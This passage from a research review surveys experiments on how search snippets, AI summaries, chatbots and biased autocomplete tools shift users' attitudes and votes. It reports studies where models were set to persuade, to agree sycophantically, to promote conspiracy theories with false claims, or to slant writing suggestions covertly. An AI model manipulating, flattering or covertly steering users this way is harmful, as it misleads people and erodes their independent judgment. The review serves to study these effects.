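Medical questions have correct answers, so people who follow a snippet may simply be trusting a source that is usually right. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) used debated claims instead: that obesity is a disease, that intellectual property rights should exist, and that students should have to wear school uniforms. They recruited 256 people and kept the 182 who completed the study and had a neutral or mild view on at least one claim. Each saw a snippet for or against a claim, above nine other results that alternated between the two sides. Participants could open any page, but fewer than a fifth clicked on anything, and about half of all clicks went to the snippet's page.

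On a seven-point scale, people who saw a supporting snippet moved an average of 0.55 points toward the claim, and people who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points away from it. The difference between the two groups is 0.70 standard deviations, which is large for a single paragraph. However, every page in the experiment had a snippet, so the result compares supporting snippets with opposing ones and doesn't show how much the box adds to the effect the same text would have as an ordinary first result.

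Individual responses also varied a lot around the averages. Of the people who leaned slightly one way and saw a snippet for the other side, 14% changed their view in the snippet's direction. Around a third of those with a slight initial leaning held it more strongly afterward, whatever they had seen.

Bink and colleagues also asked participants to explain their views, and sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as moral, economic and legal. Of the 99 people who gave a usable explanation and had not already used the snippet's kind of reason, 32% used it after reading the snippet. The researchers compared this with the one in seven, or about 14%, expected if people picked a kind of reason at random. That comparison is generous, because some kinds of reason come up more readily than others on any given topic. A group without a snippet would have provided a better baseline.

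Participants' comments suggest that they thought about what they read. One had associated intellectual property only with art but, after reading about products that people cannot do without, concluded that governments should sometimes intervene. This person's breadth increased. But if everyone who looks up the topic reads the same snippet, many will add the same consideration, and the reasons people give could become more alike.

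### Answer boxes and voice assistants in mock elections

*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,736 Americans. The experiments used past Australian elections so that hardly anyone would know the candidates. Participants read short neutral biographies, said whom they would vote for, used a simulated search engine or voice assistant, and voted again.

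In the first experiment, the search results already favored one candidate, and a box with the same slant added little to their effect. People who saw the box opened fewer results, 3.4 on average compared with 4.3, which is consistent with the drop in clicks that AI summaries cause. In the second experiment, the results alternated between the candidates, and only the box favored one, with blunt text such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate." In the third, participants chose questions from a list and heard answers that all favored the same candidate.

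Epstein and colleagues report the relative increase in votes for the favored candidate, which makes the effects look larger than a change in percentage points would. In the second experiment, the box increased those votes by 38.6%, so a candidate who would have received 50 votes out of 100 would get about 69. The table converts their other results in the same way. It also gives the standard deviation of participants' preferences on a scale from −5 to +5, which they report but do not discuss.

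| What people got | Votes for the favored candidate, starting from 50 in 100 | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted results, no box | 72 | 2.93 | 3.96 |
| Balanced results, slanted box | 69 | 3.06 | 3.90 |
| One slanted spoken answer | 72 | 2.42 | 2.76 |
| Four slanted spoken answers | 80 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| Six slanted spoken answers | 83 | 2.46 | 2.28 |

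A slanted answer box moved the average preference toward one candidate and increased the spread of preferences by about a quarter. With balanced results and no box, the spread barely changed, from 3.24 to 3.30. The wider spread looks like the case in the averaging model where some people adopt an answer and others ignore or resist it. The spread fell only when people heard six answers in a row on the same side. The model predicts this for repetition, but people near the top of the scale also had less room to differ. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a later paper, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content causes increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences.

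The size of these effects depended heavily on how little participants knew about the candidates. In one spoken answer, the favored candidate wanted closer ties with the United States and the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. The researchers swapped the names for the other group. An American who knew almost nothing else about the candidates had a sensible reason to prefer the favored one. Epstein and colleagues also left out divisive issues such as abortion, because the same answer could have pushed some participants toward a candidate and others away. This made sense for measuring an average shift, but it excluded the questions on which one shared answer would be most likely to move people's opinions further apart.

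In the second experiment, people who noticed the answer box's slant were swayed less by it. Votes for the favored candidate rose by 12.5% among those who reported bias and by 44.4% among those who did not. With slanted search results, as in the 2015 work, people who noticed the bias shifted more than those who did not. This may be because people see a one-sided claim in a single box as someone's opinion, but assume that a whole page leaning one way reflects the evidence.

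### A one-sided AI summary above balanced results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) applied this method to AI summaries in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. In April 2025, they recruited a sample of 2,004 American adults that matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person read about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

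Every participant saw a mock results page for a neutral query, such as "what should I know about raw milk?" The page listed twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the page. One group of about 400 people saw only the results. Four other groups of about the same size also saw an AI summary, which covered either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each summary of about 100 words using only the twelve results, with instructions to emphasize one side.

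After reading, participants rated the product or practice on three six-point scales (bad to good, harmful to beneficial, foolish to wise), and the researchers averaged the three ratings. Participants also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported a related policy.

| Outcome, in points on a six-point scale | Benefit summary compared with none | Harm summary compared with none |
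|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.375 | −0.398 |
| Intention to use it | +0.146 (not significant) | −0.347 |
| Policy support | +0.063 (not significant) | −0.340 |

Attitudes shifted by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. Intentions and policy support moved clearly only after a summary of harms. However, the difference in strength between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that warnings persuade more than praise. The policy questions were about restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, but higher scores appear to mean support for less restriction.

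The summary's position on the page made little difference. Moving it from the middle to the top increased its effect on attitudes by 0.145 points for benefits and 0.255 for harms, and only the increase for harms was significant. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. But in the field experiment that hid Google's summaries, only those at the very top measurably reduced clicks. Participants in Xu and colleagues' experiment had been told to look through a page, so they were likely to reach a summary in the middle, while a person who wants a quick answer from Google may never scroll that far.

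Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic and people who trusted AI more. For summaries of harms, neither familiarity nor trust made a significant difference to attitudes, although intentions and policy views shifted more among people who trusted AI more. Participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the summary may have affected those ratings. For example, someone who reads an unexpected list of benefits may decide they know less about the topic than they thought.

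The summaries contained nothing that wasn't already in the twelve search results, and people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The shift therefore came from emphasis, because the summary repeated one side's facts in a neat list. Xu and colleagues suggest that people use such a list as a mental shortcut. The shift didn't depend on participants knowing that an AI had written the summary. Almost a fifth gave the wrong answer when asked whether the page had included an AI summary, and leaving them out hardly changed the findings.

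### Why the average moved and the spread did not

The standard deviation of attitudes was 1.59 without a summary and 1.55 with either kind of summary, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing everyone a one-sided summary clearly shifted the average attitude but didn't make people's attitudes noticeably more alike.

In the averaging model, a shift of this size should have brought people's views closer together if everyone gave the summary the same weight. If the benefit summary's position was 6, the most favorable point on the scale, people would have had to move about 15% of the way toward it to raise the average from 3.43 to 3.81. The standard deviation would then also have fallen by about 15%, to about 1.35. If the summary's position was less extreme, people would have had to give it more weight, and the standard deviation would have fallen further.

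So people probably gave the summary different weights. About a quarter of those who got one did not report noticing and reading it, and their views may have hardly changed. If 15% of people had adopted the summary's position completely and the rest had ignored it, the standard deviation would have risen to about 1.7. The actual result lies between these two extremes. Alternatively, most people may have moved by a similar amount wherever they started, which would shift the average without changing the spread.

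These figures also allow a rough estimate of what happens when different people read different summaries. The first three rows of the table are measurements, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Who reads which summary | Average attitude | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads a summary | 3.43 | 1.59 |
| Everyone reads about benefits | 3.81 | 1.55 |
| Everyone reads about harms | 3.05 | 1.55 |
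| Half read about benefits and half about harms, at random | 3.43 | 1.60 |
| The more favorable half reads about benefits, the other half about harms | 3.43 | About 1.9 |

When people are assigned summaries at random, the two shifts cancel out and the spread stays about the same. When each person gets the summary that suits their existing view, the gap between the two halves grows by almost 0.8 points. The direction of this change is more reliable than its size, because the calculation assumes that people move as far toward a summary they already agree with as the average participant did. They probably move less, since they have less room on the scale and have heard more of the arguments, so 1.9 is likely an overestimate.

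### From mock pages to real searches

People with firm opinions are underrepresented in most of this research. Draws and colleagues and the 2023 snippet study excluded them, and the mock elections used candidates whom participants didn't know. Xu and colleagues did not screen anyone out, but they studied sweeteners and fluoridation, which are not usually central to a person's politics. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more divisive topics with 483 people, who read a results page with an AI summary and listened to an AI-generated podcast, in either order. Attitudes on abortion, gun control and immigration changed significantly less than attitudes on questions such as whether obesity is a disease. The weights from the snippet and summary experiments are therefore probably too high for the issues that divide people most.

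The researchers also measured opinions within minutes. Half of Xu and colleagues' participants finished the whole study in under five minutes, and nobody contacted them later to see whether the shift had lasted. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation could fade by the next day, or it could grow if the person keeps seeing the same slant. The same question applies to experiments on persuasion in conversation, where a chatbot can answer objections.

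It is less clear which way the artificial pages bias the results. Participants in the medical snippet study and in Xu and colleagues' experiment could not open links to check whether a claim was wrong. This restriction may matter less than it seems, because most Google searches with a summary end without a click to an outside site. Because the web addresses were made up, participants also could not discount a claim based on its source. People who look up a health question to make a decision may read more carefully than paid participants, or be more inclined to accept the answer they were hoping for.

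The experiment differs from ordinary use mainly in its summaries. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to emphasize one side of a page that presented both. They did not test a summary that covered benefits and harms equally, so we don't know whether a balanced answer would leave people with a broader view than the links alone. They also assigned the summaries at random, so their results don't show who would get which slant in ordinary use. Someone who worries about sweeteners and someone who wants to lose weight with them would probably type different questions.

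## Experiments on how the wording of a question shapes the answer

Even without links to choose from, people can bias an answer by how they word the question. Wording also affects ordinary search engines, which list different pages for "caffeine health risks" and "caffeine health benefits". An answer engine makes the problem worse only if people put more of their opinion into their questions than into search queries, or if the same one-sided question produces a more one-sided result than it would in a search engine.

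### Beliefs show up in queries

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) describe the narrow search effect, in which people word queries to fit their beliefs, get results that fit those queries, and change their beliefs less than they would have after a broader search.

In the first study, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and wrote the Google query they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated the direction of each query on a seven-point scale, for example from health risks to health benefits. Most queries were neutral. The share that leaned either way ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus. Even so, people's beliefs predicted the direction of their queries on all six topics, with correlations from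 0.13 to 0.24. When another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34.

These correlations are weak. Belief accounts for 2% to 12% of the variation in query direction, so a single query is weak evidence of what a person thinks. The tendency is easier to see in large groups. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, Google users in more Republican states searched relatively more for "Trump won" and "Trump win" than for the same phrases with Biden's name (a correlation of 0.53 across states). This correlation is so much higher partly because state averages smooth out differences between individuals.

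Few people seem to word their queries this way on purpose. Only 8% of those who chose their own food or drink said they had written the query to confirm what they believed, and the correlation was still 0.31 without them. People may not know or admit their motives, but they may also have a good reason for their wording, as when someone who has heard that coffee disturbs sleep asks about that. Leung told Scientific American that people often choose such terms "without realizing it".

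### Opposite queries lead to different beliefs

Leung and Urminsky tested whether wording changes beliefs by assigning search queries at random, so the groups should have started with similar beliefs on average. For example, some participants googled "nuclear energy is good" and others "nuclear energy is bad". In six such studies with 1,658 people in total, the groups' beliefs after searching differed in the direction of their queries, by between 0.29 and 1.39 standard deviations.

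The search results themselves seem to have caused the difference in beliefs, rather than hints in the queries participants were assigned. To check this, the researchers told 251 other people that they were looking at results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same page. Beliefs did not differ between these groups.

Another study let each of its 674 participants choose a food or drink and type a query into what looked like a new search engine. Whatever they typed, it showed Google's results for either the benefits or the risks of that item. Afterward, beliefs on a seven-point scale averaged 4.30 in the benefits group and 3.62 in the risks group. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97 standard deviations, but 1.97 appears to be the standard deviation itself. The averages and the test statistic imply an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations.

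The effect can extend to behavior. Leung and Urminsky had 346 undergraduates in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

However, a one-sided search does not always entrench a belief. *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?* describes an experiment in which some people were told to search for confirmation of what they were already inclined to believe. Searching reduced false belief on average whatever the goal, and the reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and had been told to confirm it. If most pages on a topic contradict a claim, even a search for support may turn up the correction.

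### The same queries on Google and ChatGPT

Leung and Urminsky tested four of the topics again with ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. They showed each of 774 people its reply to one of the two opposite queries. The table compares the resulting differences in belief with those from Google.

| Topic | Correlation between belief and own query | Effect of opposite queries on Google | Effect with ChatGPT-3.5 |
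|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Gas prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Caffeine | 0.13 | 1.08 | Unclear |

At least one of the paper's two figures for caffeine with ChatGPT must be wrong. The paper reports an effect of 0.1 standard deviations and a p-value below 0.001. With about 97 people per query, an effect of that size would give a p-value near 0.5, and a p-value below 0.001 would require an effect of almost 0.5 standard deviations.

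Neither system had a consistently larger effect across the other three topics. The effect was much larger on Google for nuclear energy, about equal for gas prices and somewhat larger with ChatGPT for crime, though chance could explain that last difference. Leung and Urminsky also ran the studies separately and did not randomize people between the two systems. The Google users searched live, while the ChatGPT group read a prepared reply.

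ChatGPT's replies mentioned the opposing view. For example, the reply about caffeine's benefits warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. This may be why the effect for nuclear energy was much smaller than on Google, where a search for "nuclear energy is bad" can return many pages that agree. Even with a caveat at the end of a reply, beliefs still differed by about half a standard deviation depending on which answer people read.

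Systems that rewrite queries could in principle remove the problem before retrieving anything. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". It did not do this consistently, and users who entered opposite queries about caffeine still ended up with different beliefs.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomized trials with 2,858 people, in which conversing with AI and searching the internet produced similar gains in political knowledge. What people learned could still differ in slant, because two people can learn the same number of facts but each learn the ones that suit their side.

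### How wording gets into a written answer

In an answer engine, a question's wording can affect both which documents the system retrieves and what the model writes from them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested the writing step with health documents. Models answered correctly most often when the question presupposed the correct answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it presupposed the opposite. The order was the same for every model and dataset.

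The answer also depends on how openly a user asks for one side. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models followed explicit requests to support or challenge a statement. Without such a request, their answers still leaned toward the user's view, but much less. Questions that begin "don't you think" probably fall in between.

The grammar of a question can change a model's answer. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine openly available models many versions of the same question about fixed facts in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one example, a person wants to sue a chain store whose local branch has closed. A model contradicted itself by answering yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The researchers distinguish this from sycophancy, in which a model gives way to a person's opinion, because here the model reasons from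 an assumption in the question.

Kim and colleagues report that a model can have high average accuracy but almost no robustness. Their test is strict, though, because a model gets credit for a case only if it answers every version correctly, and a typical yes-or-no case has about 63 versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with random errors, would pass only 4% of cases. The models tested were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest assistants.

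### People's own queries compared with a shared one

Randomly assigned queries show that wording can have an effect, but they exaggerate its usual size, because most people don't write "nuclear energy is bad" when they want to learn about nuclear energy. Leung and Urminsky addressed this in Study 4 by asking 751 people to rate their beliefs about caffeine and write their own query. Half then searched Google with the query they had written, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

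Among people who wrote their own queries, each additional point of initial belief was associated with 0.64 additional points of belief after the search. With the shared query, the figure was 0.55. So two people who began two points apart would end up about 1.3 points apart with their own queries and 1.1 with the shared one.

The averaging model turns these slopes into an estimate of how much convergence people's wording prevents. If the position of the answer rises by β points for each point of prior belief, then

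slope = (1 − w) + w × β = 1 − w(1 − β)

People who use the same query get roughly the same results, so β is about 0 and the slope of 0.55 gives a weight w of 0.45. With that weight, the slope of 0.64 for people's own queries gives β = 0.2. Convergence depends on w(1 − β), so letting people word their own queries reduced it by about a fifth.

The share of the convergence that wording undid may be larger. Leung and Urminsky report a difference of 0.14 between the slopes, but 0.64 minus 0.55 is 0.09. The numbers would agree if 0.64 leaves out the part of the effect that ran through the direction of the query, which was 0.045. The full slope would then be about 0.69, and wording would have undone three-tenths of the convergence. Given the statistical uncertainty, the share could be anywhere from a few percent to more than half. People also rate the same belief slightly differently each time,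 which lowers both slopes and makes the weight look too high and the share undone too low.

In the town voting on a congestion charge, where residents give the answer a weight of 0.2, values of β between 0.2 and 0.3 would lower the standard deviation from 2.5 to about 2.1. Beliefs would still converge, but slightly less than if everyone got the same answer, which would lower it to 2.0. But the estimate of β comes from Google searches about caffeine, and people may put more of their opinion into a question about a divisive policy or into a message to a chatbot.

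### What people ask when they search by conversation

Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned 115 participants to use a conventional search page (40 people), a chatbot (38) or a chatbot that linked to its sources (37). Participants researched universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) or the cancellation of student debt, and then wrote a short essay. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of documents, and everyone had to enter at least three queries.

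For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that leaned against their existing view from the percentage that leaned toward it. The difference was 1.5% for people who searched with links, 15.0% for those with the plain chatbot and 16.2% for those whose chatbot showed sources. Because people asked the chatbots about three and a half questions each, the increase is roughly half a question per person. People also wrote longer and more opinionated questions to the chatbots. One participant called American college "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking whether that was the real issue.

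The one-sided questions had little measurable effect on what people concluded. Attitudes hardly changed in any group, and in every group the essays favored people's original views by about 35 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the neutral chatbot may have given fairly balanced information even when the questions were one-sided.

After writing their essays, participants read two new articles, one supporting their original view and one opposing it. On a five-point scale, chatbot users rated their agreement with the supporting article 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than with the opposing one, compared with a difference of 0.8 for people who had used links. The analysis adjusted for initial attitudes, but the experiment used only one pair of articles and groups of about 40 people. Although attitudes and essays did not change, the result suggests that chatbot users became more receptive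 to their own side's arguments, which might affect what they believe after many more searches.

### Systems that agree with the user

In their second experiment, Sharma and colleagues tested one chatbot that agreed with the user and one that disagreed. They recruited 148 new people and compared them with the 75 who had used a neutral chatbot in the first experiment, for a total of 223 (the paper's introduction gives 213). The agreeing version retrieved only neutral documents and ones on the user's side, and was instructed to favor that side. The opposing version did the same for the other side. The table also includes the people who used links in the first experiment.

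| Measure | Links | Neutral chatbot | Agreeing chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net share of queries toward the user's view | 1.5% | 15.6% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| Change toward the user's original view, six-point scale | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Net share of essay sentences on the user's side | 35.4% | 34.8% | 51.7% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the congenial article | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |

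The agreeing chatbot nearly tripled how much people's questions leaned toward one side. After it presented one side's case, some users asked for more of it. One replied, "Tell me about the arguments in favor of sanctuary cities." Attitudes shifted slightly toward more extreme views, though the shift was only marginally significant. The opposing chatbot changed people's essays more than their questions or beliefs.

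On average, users recognized that the opposing chatbot leaned against them, but they did not rate the agreeing chatbot as significantly more biased than the neutral one.

An answer can therefore influence the next question, in news searches as well as with chatbots. In *The Power of Framing* (2025), researchers varied the headlines people saw as they searched for news over several rounds. The headlines affected the wording of later queries, especially the next one, although people's own earlier queries had more influence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this loop can mislead even a careful person. Someone who looks only where their hypothesis predicts confirmation will keep finding it, and will overrate that evidence unless they allow for how they searched.

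Sharma and colleagues' agreeing chatbot differed from the neutral one in both its sources and its opinions. An experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, tested the effects of one-sided information and a flattering tone separately (*AI-Supported Information Seeking*, August 2026). Participants received information for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own.

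People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Those who tended to see machines as reliable judges were more easily swayed by biased content, but people with more prior trust in AI were less easily swayed. This last result conflicts with what Xu and colleagues found for AI summaries, perhaps partly because Xu's team measured trust only after people had read the page. The experimenters chose the slant without regard to what participants believed, so the strong effect shows that biased sources can move a whole group, not that people's own wording would divide it.

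### How much of the gain is lost again

The first experiment by Sharma and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the bias a chatbot removes and the bias it adds. People who had links opened an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other, so 58% agreed with them. Chatbot users had no articles to choose from, but they spent an average of 117 seconds on replies that agreed with them and 79 seconds on replies that did not, so agreeable material took up 60% of that time. Reading time varied enormously between people, and clicks and seconds are different units. Still, in this experiment, the bias added through users' questions and attention seems to have roughly offset the bias removed by taking away link choice.

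Neither system changed attitudes noticeably. Browsing records show that, outside the laboratory, partisans only slightly favor links that match their views. The estimate from Study 4 suggests that query wording also offsets only part of the convergence that a shared answer would cause. The danger is greater when the system also leans toward the user's views, because its answers then encourage more one-sided questions.

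These results may not hold for current assistants. Sharma and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and ChatGPT-3.5 is even older. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a much larger experiment in March 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting stock returns and judging an economic policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, but for only some of the decisions.

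The default opening message to the chatbot stated the participant's leaning, though participants could edit it. As critics of sycophancy would expect, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported that leaning. Yet the two sides' choices ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the sides to move apart.

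This is probably because people had not thought of some of the other 38% of considerations. Answers also became more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, most of the convergence disappeared, but the sides did not move significantly further apart than they did without a chat.

Few of these decisions involved political issues on which people resist new arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann also had no group whose opening message was neutral, so their experiment does not show how much closer the two sides would have come if people had not stated their leanings.

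## Experiments on how far a chatbot can move opinions

In the averaging model, a shift in belief depends on the weight a person gives an answer and the answer's distance from their own view. Most experiments measure only the shift, and their results are hard to compare because researchers gave the chatbots very different tasks. In the largest experiments, they told the model to persuade people to take one side. In others, the model had a hidden slant while it helped with another task, and in a few it answered as it normally would. A model that argues for one side takes a position near the end of the scale, so it can move people a long way even if they give its answer only modest weight.

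### Chatbots told to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them of a set position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants needed only two turns to be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven, or about nine minutes.

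Agreement ended up 9.4 points higher in the average condition than in the control group. People who initially disagreed with the statement moved further, by 15.2 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Much of this effect doesn't need a conversation. Some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model, which is the closest thing in the study to an AI summary. Conversations with the same model were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, so the message alone had about two-thirds of the effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues may simply have had enough participants to detect the difference.

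The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Telling it about the person's views and background added only 0.4 points. Instructing it to focus on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy they tried, including storytelling and moral appeals. This raised the effect to 10.6 points, from 8.3 when the model was simply told to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

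Training also mattered. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ordinary product updates can have effects just as large. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August one, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

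Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, an account by the UK government institute that helped run the study, suggests a model that keeps adding claims eventually runs out of reliable ones.

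Hackenburg and colleagues report average shifts, but the larger movement among opponents hints at how the spread of opinion changed. Suppose half the participants started at 25 and half at 75. If opponents moved 15.2 points and everyone together moved 9.4, supporters must have moved 3.6, and the gap between the two camps would shrink from 50 points to about 38. Because the shifts are measured against a control group, they aren't just extreme ratings drifting back toward the middle. If each camp instead talked to a chatbot on its own side, and both responded as these supporters did, the gap would grow to only about 57. One-sided chatbots therefore seem better at winning over opponents than at strengthening the views of supporters, partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

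### Voters in three elections

People's choice of president is harder to change. Two months before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron (*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). That is about four times the effect measured for traditional advertisements in 2016 and 2020. Waldron reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump, while Czarnek told Science in Poland that the figure was 2.3.

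The team repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 national elections, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. In Massachusetts, conversations about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than 10 points. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump by 2024 and probably less about psychedelics policy, which may explain part of the difference.

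Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect remained a month later, and that the chatbots persuaded a candidate's opponents more than they encouraged supporters. As in the British study, facts were central to persuasion, and a chatbot that could not use them was far less persuasive.

### Conspiracy theories and economic misconceptions

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can change a firm belief comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

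*Science*, which published the paper, has since attached an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems without retracting the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the participant screening rules as the paper described, and problems with the public dataset made some values hard to reproduce. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers reported the inconsistencies themselves and maintain that a reanalysis supports the findings.

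Later experiments make the basic effect hard to doubt, whatever its exact size in the original study. *Just the Facts* (2026) includes a test with 903 people in which belief fell by roughly 10 points more after a debunking conversation than in a control group. The reduction was 8.7 points among people with low trust in AI and 11.9 among those with high trust, a difference that could be due to chance. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), by a separate Dutch and German team, concluded that chatbots succeed even though people know they are AI. People seem to have responded to the arguments more than to any special authority of AI.

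The same method can also promote conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it did. However, debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the increase in belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

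People's views of the source matter when politics is involved. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When a message described ChatGPT as biased against the participant's party, the fall was up to 28% smaller. Participants who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, but most of the effect remained.

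Everyone in that experiment had a conversation, and the researchers had selected people for holding a misconception, so some of the 1.20-point change may be drift that would have happened anyway. For the question of spread, it matters more that people moved unevenly. Among those who had strongly agreed with the misconception and received no warning, 34% abandoned it completely. Each of them moved at least 3 points, so they alone lowered the average for strong believers by at least a full point. It looks more like some people adopted the answer and others largely ignored it than like everyone moved the same fraction of the way.

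### A hidden slant in a writing assistant

In all these conversations, the chatbot openly argued for a position. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues instead biased an autocomplete tool's suggestions, in two experiments with 2,582 people. The study followed up *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about the effects of social media with a similar tool. Dolan (2026) gives the fullest account of the newer study in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

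In the first of the two new experiments, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardized tests. As some of them typed, GPT-3.5 suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing, and they could accept a suggestion by pressing a key. A control group wrote without help. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

Afterward, people who had used the slanted tool were nearly half a point more favorable to testing than the control group, on a five-point scale. The list had a smaller effect. The attitude shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion. They were not a random sample, and many of them probably disliked the tool's suggestions, so one might have expected their attitudes to shift less, or even in the opposite direction.

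The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked the 1,097 participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. People who wrote with the slanted tool, now running on GPT-4, moved toward its position, while the control group did not move.

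Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings worked better, probably because they pointed to a political opponent. In their experiment too, a message about bias in general left people more open to persuasion than one about bias against their party. People also had little reason to be suspicious of the writing tool, since most of them called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Dolan.

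The researchers measured attitudes only in the short term, so nobody knows how much of this shift would last a month. They also could not tell why it happened. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or the tool may have kept one side's arguments in their minds. Both explanations depend on the user writing something. An answer engine mostly gives people text to read, so the weaker effect of the list is the better guide to its influence.

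### Ordinary answers about history and politics

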